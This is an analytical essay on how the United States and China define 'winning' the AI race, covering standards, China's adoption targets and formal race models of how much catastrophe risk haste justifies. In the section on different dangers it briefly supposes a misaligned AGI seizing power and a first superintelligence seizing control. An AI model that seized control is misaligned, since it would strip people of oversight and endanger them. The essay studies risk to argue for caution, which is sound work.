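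China's record with similar projects is a reason for caution about what the agreement will achieve. China signed many memorandums on standards with countries in its Belt and Road infrastructure program, but Sheehan and Feldgoise report that Chinese experts say these have "no substance". They found little evidence, apart from a few railways, that standards had locked those countries into Chinese suppliers. Chinese ministries also compete with one another. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2021), several fought a research project called China Standards 2035 because they thought it would take away their power to set standards.

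### Does the most capable country write the rules?

Anthropic argues that the political systems in which the most advanced AI is created will shape the rules for developing and using it. One plausible mechanism is that the developers of the first model with a dangerous ability are the first to discover the risk and design tests for it, and other countries may copy those tests because they have nothing better. The White House likewise expects the risks in American frontier models to be a preview of what adversaries will soon have.

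The European Union has no company at the very front of AI development, but access to its market gives it influence over foreign AI companies. Its AI Act, which took effect in August 2024, applies to any that sell there. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave Europe if the rules were too strict. It stayed, presumably because Europe has about 450 million potential users, many of them well off.

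The Council of Europe, a human rights organization whose 46 member countries include neither the United States nor China, drafted the first international treaty on AI. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it in 2024, according to Daily Sabah's *UK, EU, US ink 1st international treaty on artificial intelligence*. The treaty gives each government considerable choice in how to carry it out, which helps explain why so many could agree to it.

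The Chinese-led standard on data quality also dates from 2024, when American models were clearly ahead. Chinese engineers gained influence over the standard by drafting it.

Capability still matters. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying some of the AI Act's main obligations, partly because it worried that Europe was falling behind. Huawei could not have shaped 5G standards without good engineers. A country with leading developers has more expertise to offer a standards committee, but it has little effect if the experts don't take part or the government keeps the tests secret.

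The claim also has a timing problem. Chinese models were about four to six months behind American ones in the summer of 2026, while a formal standard takes at least 18 months. By the time a committee finishes, Chinese developers will probably have matched the American model that led when work began. Abiri similarly argues that countries that deregulate give up lasting safeguards for a lead that disappears within months. American companies could keep producing new leading models while the standard was being written, but the committee would care more about whether their experts kept attending its meetings.

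### Participation, allies and credibility

A government that wants to shape formal standards should pay for good engineers to attend the meetings, especially those from smaller companies that cannot spare the time. The engineers should bring drafts, because early drafts often strongly influence the final text. China already gives its companies money and experts for this. Laurie Locascio, head of the American National Standards Institute, argues that leadership in standards "requires playing the long game", according to CSIS's *Standards and Statecraft*.

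Trying to exclude China would probably backfire. American and European standards experts told Sheehan and Feldgoise that the attempt would likely destroy the international standards system, leaving companies to make different versions of a product for different markets. Washington would do better to report any cheating and win votes from allies and undecided countries.

Those countries need a reason to trust American proposals. CEIAS quotes Blablová's view that Washington's quickly changing policies, including its brief restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's models, could make China look like the more predictable partner. Publishing the testing framework and giving CAISI a permanent leader would be small first steps toward changing that impression.

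A useful definition of winning would specify what the rules should achieve, not just who wrote them. For example, one goal might be that by 2030, every country with a frontier developer requires tests of whether new models can help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. China could meet this goal too, and Americans would be safer if it did. The two governments' talks on AI in 2026 could advance such a goal more than competing for committee seats would.

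Developing more powerful models faster would do little to help a country set standards. Releasing a model three months early does not win a vote at ISO, and a serious accident would make other countries less willing to follow American advice. Speed may matter for the protocols that agents use to communicate, because companies could settle on one before any committee does. But publishing a good protocol early does not require skipping safety tests on a new model. Mistakes are also easier to reverse than in a race to AGI, because ISO reviews its standards at least every five years and a country that loses a vote can try again.

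## What Chinese leaders count as success

Chinese leaders have set targets for how widely the country uses AI, and they want an AI industry that can survive foreign sanctions. They have not named a date for reaching AGI or a lead over the United States that would count as victory. Some Chinese companies and commentators have other goals, and readers can easily mistake a chief executive's ambitions for state policy.

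### The AI Plus targets

The most exact Chinese criterion for success comes from the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), better known as the AI Plus plan. The plan, adopted on August 21, 2025, and published five days later, aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, people's well-being, government and international cooperation. It calls for the "penetration rate" of new intelligent devices and AI agents to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025).

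These targets have thresholds and dates, which most American definitions of winning lack, but it is less clear what they measure. A penetration rate could be the share of people who use such products, the share of firms that do, or the share of new phones and computers with AI built in. If 95 percent of new phones come with an AI agent but only 40 percent of their owners use it, China passes the 2030 target measured by phones sold and misses it by 50 percentage points measured by use.

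*Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that China aimed to integrate AI across 90 percent of the economy by 2030. That would be far more ambitious than China's real target. A farmer with an AI phone might count toward the real target even if AI did none of the work on the farm.

The AI Plus targets are also absolute. China can reach 90 percent whatever happens in the United States, and the United States could reach it too. A related manufacturing policy adds a relative goal. Officials plan to build an open-source ecosystem that leads the world and to select 1,000 companies as models for others, according to a translation of *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* by CSET, a Georgetown University research center.

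### The five-year plan

China's legislature passed the country's 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, on March 12, 2026. VandeHei reports that AI appears in it 52 times, about five times as often as in the previous plan.

Readers disagreed about the plan's tone. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights a promise of "extraordinary measures" to make China a global leader in AI and other technologies, and notes that many researchers found the plan confident. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had made seven of the 28 highest-scoring models on one index. Both readings can be right if Beijing is more ambitious about chips and adoption than about frontier models. Chan connects the "extraordinary measures" mainly to semiconductors, and the German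 Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* concludes that the focus is on spreading AI through the economy.

The plan mentions AGI once, in a phrase that Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* translates as "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, describes this as the term's first appearance in a major national policy document since a brief mention at a Politburo session in 2023. It describes the wording as deliberately cautious, since "exploring pathways" implies no deadline or preferred method.

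The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, is also ambiguous, because it can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI. Qian thinks it was safe to read it as general-purpose AI in 2017 but not in 2026, because the new plan lists general-purpose models separately. Qian's argument about the meaning is good, but the goal has no threshold or date, so it commits the government to very little.

### Self-reliance

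Self-reliance, as a measure of success, is how much of the AI stack China could keep running and improving if foreign suppliers cut it off. Xi stressed self-reliance and practical applications in AI at a Politburo study session in April 2025. *Plenums and Plans in China* (Harris, 2026) notes that the five-year plan aims to increase self-reliance, especially in science and technology.

Self-reliance can conflict with model capability. Suppose Chinese developers get 100 units of new compute a year, 60 from imported chips and 40 from Chinese ones. Beijing then limits imports to 20 units, and the extra orders help Chinese chipmakers raise their output to 50. The total falls from 100 units to 70, which sets back the developers, but the supply that would survive an American cutoff rises from 40 to 50.

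Chan calls China's chip effort "Manhattan Project-like", a comparison an American commission also used when it proposed a program to acquire AGI. China had planned since 2014 to become a global leader in all major parts of the semiconductor industry by 2030. Chan argues that American restrictions, first on Huawei and later on chips and chipmaking tools, made this goal an urgent priority.

The effort is still far from its goal. Chinese chipmakers have won a large share of their home market, but they cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. They have to print the finest patterns in several steps on older machines, which ruins more chips and raises costs. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the advanced machine, but Chan expects commercial use to be years away.

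The United States and China could both become self-reliant, so both could win by this definition. However, Washington uses Chinese dependence on American technology as leverage, which it would lose if China became self-reliant.

### Growth under Party control

In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi compared AI to a legendary horse that can run a thousand *li* in a day, and said it should run both fast and steadily. 央视网's *面对AI时代之问 习近平以三喻作答* (2026), a state television commentary, explains that speed stands for development and steadiness for safety. Xi also said AI should be a symphony of global cooperation instead of one country's solo. He was speaking to an international audience at an event that also marked the creation of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so the speech is better evidence of the image Xi wants to project than of how Beijing would trade safety against speed.

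For Chinese leaders, safety also includes the security of the Communist Party. Puel (2026) argues in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from preserving Party control. According to VandeHei, Chen Yixin, who runs China's main intelligence agency, warned in September 2026 that AI could help wage "cognitive warfare" against the country and threaten its political and ideological security. The need for control limits the other goals, so a chatbot that doubled office productivity but spread criticism of Xi would probably not count as a success.

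### What companies and commentators want

Several Chinese companies openly pursue AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI "now appears to be a certainty" and that AI would then advance to superintelligence, according to ChinaTalk's *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* (2025). DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described three routes to AGI that the company is betting on. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

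Many Chinese researchers imagine AGI differently from their American counterparts. Leading American laboratories expect AI to automate programming and then AI research. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, instead describes a model that predicts the result of an action, acts through a robot, observes what happens and learns from it. Qian finds parts of this idea across Chinese companies and universities, though DeepSeek has shown little interest in robots. This loop would be much slower than one that runs only in software, but it would make use of China's factories.

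CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes developers who see AI adoption as a route to AGI. They expect data from every kind of human activity to help produce AGI, which would then improve the systems that collect the data. So a company that puts AI into factories and city services may also be pursuing AGI.

Some of the talk about AGI is marketing. Zhang gave the interview shortly before Zhipu sold shares to the public. In *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, the blogger afraw describes a "faith gap" among Chinese technologists, who constantly talk about AGI without believing in it. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, makes no such claims and argues that China should use AI to solve practical problems.

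Chinese commentators, like American ones, disagree about how to measure success in AI. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理*, treats model rankings as signs of progress, noting that Kimi K3 ranked fourth of 189 models in one comparison. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), the scholar Jiang Yuhao judges AI by productivity outside the technology industry and finds little improvement, especially in America.

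### Is China racing to AGI?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, makes the best-known case that China is not racing the United States to superintelligence in order to dominate the world. His chapter "The Most Dangerous Fiction" concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote this passage, add that neither country has imposed secrecy and technology controls like those of the nuclear arms race.

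In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh finds it plausible that AI will eventually let the leader turn its advantage into a lasting global one. But he disputes the claim that China is already trying to reach AGI first.

Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. He said China is instead racing to make models cheaper to run, get more people to use them, and put AI into robots, cars and other physical products. Robotics is a key target of a new $138 billion state venture fund. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes these priorities to both limits on the industry and Beijing's policies.

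The Wire China argues that Beijing's interest in deployment doesn't mean China does not care about AGI, citing the strength of Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Those models are good evidence that Chinese companies want to reach the frontier, but weaker evidence of what the government wants, since the government did not build them.

There are signs that Chinese officials are becoming more interested in AGI. Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks of AGI as machines that can act in and adapt to the physical and social world, briefed Xi and his colleagues at the April 2025 Politburo session. In January 2026 the Party's main newspaper published *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, a conversation about why the world is paying attention to superintelligence.

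In November, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), which warns that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals humans did not expect and might threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Two months earlier, VandeHei had written that China does not get worked up about "humanity-ending rogue AI".

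Fear of superintelligence is different from a plan to build it first. The *Qiushi* article argues for international governance but does not call for slower development, and some readers think it reflects the journal's view more than a change in policy. Qian's summary of Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced, still fits the evidence best, although several companies are closer to convinced.

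### Unwilling, or short of chips?

China's effort at the frontier is modest, perhaps because its leaders do not want to race to AGI, or perhaps because they want to but lack the chips. The difference matters because a chip shortage could end within a few years.

Much of the usual evidence fits both explanations. A government with no interest in AGI would promote cheap models and practical uses, but so would one waiting for better chips. Suppose an observer considers the two explanations equally likely, and puts the chance of such policies at 90 percent if China is unwilling to pursue AGI and 80 percent if it is only short of chips. Seeing the policies would raise the observer's estimate that China is unwilling from 50 percent to just 53 percent.

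How China uses newly available chips would be better evidence of its leaders' priorities than another speech about AI in manufacturing. Suppose Chinese companies receive 100,000 additional advanced chips, and Beijing influences how they use them. If shortages had been holding China back, many of the chips would probably go into one large training run, whereas if its leaders were unwilling to pursue such runs, most would go to serving hospitals, factories and app users. To use invented numbers, say the chance of a large run is 70 percent under the shortage explanation and 20 percent under the other. If the two explanations started out equally likely, seeing a large run would raise the probability of the shortage explanation to 78 percent.

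Other useful evidence would be an order to pool several companies' chips, a halt to the release of leading models' weights, or military-style secrecy around one laboratory. A government that mainly wanted adoption would have reason to avoid all three. Another open question is whether money is the real limit. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

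For the companies, the evidence already favors a chip shortage as the explanation. Moonshot expects much longer gaps between its major models if it loses access to rented American chips, so it evidently wants to train them. The state looks less willing, because it could have concentrated China's scarce chips in a single AGI project and has not visibly done so. But a shortage can also influence what people believe about AGI. Qian suggests that researchers who cannot get enough compute have a reason to favor theories of AGI in which robots and factories matter more. Someone who adopted such a theory because of the shortage might still believe it after the shortage ended.

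### How officials and online publics read DeepSeek

The same event can look like success to one government and failure to another. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) examines reactions to DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that alarmed Washington in January 2025. It compares US government documents, articles from the Chinese state outlet Xinhuanet, and discussions on Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, all from the following months.

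DeepSeek had trained R1 on Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia had made less powerful so that it could sell them in China under the export controls. The four groups saw these chips in very different ways:

| Whose texts | What the chips mainly meant |
|---|---|
| US government | A chokepoint that leaks |
| Xinhuanet | A blockade that failed |
| Reddit users | A risk to Nvidia's share price |
| Zhihu users | A sign that China still depended on Nvidia's software |

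When DeepSeek trained a good model on restricted chips, American officials saw a reason to tighten the restrictions. Xinhuanet cited the same model as proof that sanctions only push Chinese firms to innovate. Engineers on Zhihu were less triumphant than the state media because they knew that DeepSeek still relied on Nvidia's programming tools.

Liu and Widder argue that talk of a race helps create one. Officials use such talk to justify spending and restrictions, and people then cite the resulting data centers and export rules as proof that the race is real. Neither government gave up on building more computing capacity in response to R1's efficiency.

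The study covers only one model and a few months. Reddit and Zhihu users who discuss AI are mostly enthusiasts, so their views may differ from the wider public's. Government documents and state news articles also have different purposes, and Xinhuanet's articles are better evidence of what Beijing wants people to think than of what Xi's advisers tell him. Although comparing texts can show that officials talked about a race while they spent money, it cannot show that the talk increased spending.

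### When the definitions do not match

The US and Chinese governments measure different things, so both could win by their own standards. Suppose that in December 2030 the best American model is nine months ahead, 92 percent of Chinese adults use an AI agent, and Chinese companies make 85 percent of the AI chips sold in China. American officials who count model capability could declare victory, even though Nvidia would have lost a large market, and so could Chinese officials who count adoption and self-reliance.

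Different definitions also lead each side to misread the other. An American who treats AI Plus as a plan to automate 90 percent of the economy will overestimate Chinese ambitions, while one who looks only for a national AGI program may overlook what Chinese companies are doing. Chinese analysts face a new difficulty since Trump ordered federal agencies on September 29, 2026, to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry had already said that it "attaches importance" to his adoption of the term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). An analyst in Beijing who sees a Pentagon budget for "super intelligence" may find it hard to tell whether the money is for superhuman AI or for ordinary tools such as office chatbots.

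If Washington mistakenly believes that China is racing to build AGI, its response can lead China to start. Suppose Beijing rates the harm from a crash AGI program at 10 and the harm from facing an American superintelligence without its own at 40. If the program would prevent the second harm, it is worth starting once Beijing sees more than a 25 percent chance that the United States is racing and will succeed. American speeches and export controls that raise Beijing's estimate from 15 percent to 30 percent would be enough to start a Chinese program, even if Chinese leaders' ambitions had not changed. Washington would then take the program as evidence that China had been racing all along.

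American chip restrictions made China's old ambition to produce its own chips far more urgent. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may likewise feel compelled to race to superintelligence if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted.

### Do capabilities matter more than intentions?

Qian argues that analysts should pay less attention to what Chinese leaders and researchers say about AGI and more to what they build. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, reported in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai had already announced a system that found more than 100 new designs for neural networks in two days. An American laboratory might have described this work as recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI without human help, but neither MiniMax nor the Shanghai laboratory did.

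A company that automated research only to save on salaries could still end up with a very powerful model if its system began to improve quickly. Leaders can also change their minds in a week, while chip factories and research teams take years to build. It therefore makes sense to look at China's chips, engineers and models when judging how soon it could mount a serious effort, and to prepare in case it does.

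China's intentions still affect how Washington should respond, because openly racing could push an undecided Beijing to race too. China's capabilities do not suggest that it is about to win. Chan told Congress that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only compute and the race to AGI mattered.

Beijing can also plan around its rival's capabilities and ignore its intentions. It would see that the United States has far more compute and that leading American companies openly want AI to take over AI research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set 2028 as the target for AI that can build its own successor. A Chinese planner who followed this rule would have more reason for alarm than an American planner who applied it to China. If both governments planned this way, they could end up in a race neither wanted, unless each could check how the other was using its largest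 chip clusters.

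## How a definition of winning sets the risk worth taking

A government can often improve its chance of winning by moving faster, but haste may make a disaster more likely. The Department of War told officials that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, but it gave no figures. How much danger a country should accept depends on how much worse losing is than winning, and on how much speed improves its chance of winning.

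### A threshold for haste

Let *W* be the value of a future in which a country wins, *L* the value of one in which it loses, and *D* the value of a catastrophe. Each value covers the whole outcome, not just the prize, so *L* is high if life after a defeat goes on much as before. If the country moves carefully, it wins with probability *p* and there is no catastrophe. If it rushes, it causes a catastrophe with probability *r*. If it rushes and there is no catastrophe, it wins with probability *q*, which is higher than *p*.

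The careful pace is worth *pW* + (1 − *p*)*L*. Haste is worth (1 − *r*)(*qW* + (1 − *q*)*L*) + *rD*. Haste is therefore the better choice only if

*r* < (*q* − *p*)(*W* − *L*) / (*qW* + (1 − *q*)*L* − *D*)

The numerator of the fraction is the gain from hurrying, which is the extra chance of winning multiplied by how much better winning is than losing. The denominator is how much a country that hurried would lose in a catastrophe.

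Suppose, for illustration, that haste raises the chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, that winning is worth 100 and that a catastrophe is worth 0. If losing is also worth 0, haste is worthwhile as long as the risk of catastrophe is below 16.7 percent. If losing is worth 80, the limit is 2.2 percent. An official who thinks defeat would be worse than catastrophe, at −50, could accept a risk of up to 37.5 percent.

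If haste does not change the odds of winning, the limit on the risk worth taking is zero, because the country gains nothing from the added danger. This happens when the rival speeds up by the same amount. Haste could even lower the odds. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), mentions the possibility that small accidents turn the public against AI and stall the country that hurried.

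The limit also falls if a catastrophe is scored far below 0. Someone who counts the lives of future generations might score human extinction at −1,000. The limit is then 0.9 percent if losing is worth 0, and 0.2 percent if losing is worth 80.

Nobody knows the true value of *r*. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that racing to superintelligence carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. It cites surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Those researchers were judging AI in general, so their answers are weak evidence of how much risk haste adds. But if 15 percent is about right, haste is barely worth it for someone who thinks losing is as bad as catastrophe, and far from worth it for someone who rates losing at 80.

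### The six criteria compared

Losing is worth more if the loss can be reversed. If permanent defeat is worth 0 but the loser has an 80 percent chance of recovering completely, losing is worth 80. The table applies the formula to each criterion, assuming a 50 percent chance of winning at a careful pace. The values are rough guesses, so the order of the rows matters more than the exact limits.

| Victory criterion | Value of losing | Can the loser recover? | Chance of winning with haste | Highest risk worth taking | Same, if catastrophe is worth −1,000 |
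|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching AGI first, if it brings a decisive strategic advantage | 0 | Almost never | 60% | 16.7% | 0.9% |
| Gaining a military advantage | 50 | Sometimes, but perhaps only after a lost war | 55% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| Leading on model capability | 80 | Yes, with a better model | 60% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Supplying most of the world's AI | 90 | Yes, but slowly where customers are locked in | 52% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
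| Setting the standards and rules | 90 | Yes, at the next review or vote | 51% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Raising productivity at home | 95 | Yes, by adopting AI later | 52% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

The first row depends heavily on the assumption that reaching AGI first gives a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that losing the race to AGI would be much less frightening without such an advantage. If losing is worth 80, the highest risk worth taking to reach AGI first is 2.2 percent, the same as for a lead in capability.

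Haste matters little in the bottom three rows because faster frontier development is a poor way to win customers or committee votes, or to raise productivity. A government that has one of these goals but talks as if it were in a race to AGI may accept roughly 80 to 160 times as much risk as its own goal justifies.

### Different dangers

Each way of competing makes different disasters more likely. Loss of control is the main danger when countries compete to reach AGI or lead on capability, while competing for market share mostly increases misuse. Competing for military advantage or racing to AGI can lead to escalation. Adopting AI rapidly to raise productivity can disrupt the economy. Competing to set rules is the safest, unless a country tries to win others over by having as few rules as possible.

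These dangers differ in size. A recession might reduce the value of an outcome from 100 to 90, which the formula can represent by setting *D* to 90 instead of 0. With the productivity figures in the table, a government could then accept a 1.3 percent risk of such a recession, compared with 0.1 percent for a catastrophe.

Small risks also add up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call an event catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad, and they describe five ways AI could cause one. A misaligned AGI could seize power, or people could use an obedient one to dominate the world. A country could start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI. A series of smaller disruptions could end in collapse, or people could gradually hand over so many decisions that they lost control without any single system disobeying. If haste added a 4 percent chance of each, and the five were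 independent, the chance of at least one would be 18.5 percent, above even the 16.7 percent limit. That chance would be lower if the same failures caused several of them.

### When the rival may hurry too

The threshold formula takes the rival's behavior as given. Abraham and colleagues model two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance *x* of being first, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. Against a rival that keeps to the normal pace, accelerating pays if

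(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is the same gain from haste as in the threshold formula. Suppose *A* is 100, *x* is 0.4 and *c* is 5. If coming second is worth 0, the gain from haste is 10, so each country accelerates whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If coming second is worth 80, the gain is 2, and neither country has a reason to break an agreement on keeping the normal pace. The definition of winning can therefore decide whether an agreement would last.

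Even in the second case, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too. If restraint doesn't make the disaster less likely, the country faces the loss *c* either way, so the size of *c* doesn't affect its choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race with this feature and disputes the common intuition that a large enough disaster would deter everyone.

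Roussel and colleagues get a different result because they assume that only the winner's precautions matter. In their model, a careful country can still win, and there is no catastrophe if it does, so restraint lowers the danger even when the rival races. With two equally capable countries and a prize that goes entirely to the winner, the model's formulas imply that being careful is the better choice against a careful rival if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Against a racing rival, it has to be at least 8.9 times as bad. If the outcome depends more on luck, these figures fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

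Which assumption is better depends on the danger. If the first superintelligence either seizes control or prevents later ones from doing so, only the winner's precautions matter. If any careless developer could cause a disaster, as with a model that helps make biological weapons, the rival's haste is dangerous whoever wins. Roussel and colleagues concede that the loser might go on to build its own system. (Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence before it is safe, and another is Dung.)

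### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

The best-known formal model of an AI race lets the competitors choose how careful to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set it up as follows:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and *μ*. A high *μ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0, no precautions, and 1, complete safety.
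3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. The AI works with probability *s*, using the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. The number *e* measures enmity.

With an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, so losing has a value of 0. An enmity of 0.2 gives losing a value of 80.

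The model then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in that case the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, each team chooses complete safety. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and *μ* = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60 percent.

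If teams know everyone's capabilities, the leader needs only a lead large enough to discourage the runner-up from cutting corners to overtake it. Its safety level is its lead in capability divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. The next table gives the risk of disaster that the model's formulas imply when *μ* is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
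|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never makes the race safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, but reduces the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

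The surprising result is that teams are safest when they know neither their own capabilities nor anyone else's, because a team that might be well ahead has less reason to take risks. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capabilities or everyone's depends on the enmity between them and on how much skill matters.

Nobody can measure *μ* or *e* for the United States and China, so the percentages are not forecasts. They also depend on the model's assumption that the highest score always wins, however small the lead.

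### A later model of races between states

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops that assumption. Its model keeps the trade-off between safety and performance but has only two states, and luck helps decide which one wins. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a lead in performance improves a state's odds of winning. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins about 55 percent of the time if decisiveness is 1, and 88 percent if it is 10.

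More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to bring victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the atomic bomb as an example. While it was unclear whether anyone could build one, American, German and Soviet scientists openly published important results on nuclear fission. Once success looked likely, the Americans became secretive, spent far more to move faster, and went ahead with the first test even though some physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

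Their model also corrects the earlier result on information. States that learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners to win. The second effect is stronger only when the race is very decisive. In one of their examples, making capabilities public increases the danger once decisiveness passes 6 and reduces it below that.

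The missile race of the late 1950s shows how ignorance of a rival's strength can push a country to race. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose such cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it.

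For AI, much depends on whether governments think a small lead will be decisive. People who expect automated research to turn a lead of a few months into permanent dominance are describing a highly decisive race, the most dangerous kind in this model. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a similar point without the mathematics, arguing that the assumptions that might lead Washington to race also imply a high risk of war, of losing control of the AI and of undermining democracy. It describes a trust dilemma, in which both countries would rather hold back together but neither is sure the other will.

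### Does a large lead buy safety?

The race models partly support the claim that a large lead makes the leader safer. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with full information and an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, while one that is 1 ahead takes no risk. Anthropic uses this argument to support its target of a 12-to-24-month lead, and adds that talks with China on AI safety would go best if the United States were far ahead.

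Recent events only weakly support the point about talks. In the autumn of 2026, the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents and on human involvement in military decisions, although Chinese models were only four to six months behind that summer. But both agreements are vague, and a larger American lead might have produced firmer ones.

The main objection is that the leader's safety also depends on how the rival responds. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states that can deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the two sides are moderately hostile, the one that is behind uses the risky technology only if it catches up. But a state that expects to lose everything has little reason to be careful, and Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in this model a larger gap between the two sides raises the risk when hostility is high.

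*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds some evidence from an experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on their position in the race and on what their opponents had done. Raising the maximum risk from 0.6 to 0.9 made no significant difference, and neither did the participants' general attitude to risk. Governments have advisers and more time to think than the participants did, but they also have more to lose by falling behind.

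Rendall and colleagues also worry about war. They note that AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side may misjudge how far ahead the other is. Taiwan makes many of the world's advanced chips, and they fear that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in fighting.

How a country gets its lead also matters. If it cuts back on testing, it takes on risk now in return for safety later, but it may never use the lead for safety work. If it denies chips to its rival, its own developers don't have to hurry, but the rival has more reason to feel threatened. A lead is most likely to improve safety if the leader commits in advance to using part of it for testing, and if the rival believes it won't be dominated if it falls behind.

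### How much speed safety rules cost

Many arguments for moving fast assume that safety rules would make the United States lose its lead. The blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate this effect in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He looked at bills in California and New York that would make the largest developers publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results.

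Alexander estimated that two nonprofits that do similar tests spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumed a large company would spend $25 million, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more he expected training GPT-6 to cost. People at AI companies told him that paperwork, staff and delays would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1 percent of training costs. He added perhaps another 1 percent for likely future demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

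Alexander put the American advantage in compute at ten to one. An extra cost of 2 percent would reduce it to about 9.8 to one, which amounts to a delay of about five days if leading developers' compute grows fourfold each year.

He also thinks the rules might speed up the United States relative to China. Cybersecurity rules make it harder for Chinese spies to steal models, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle. Modest rules might prevent an accident that would lead to much harsher ones.

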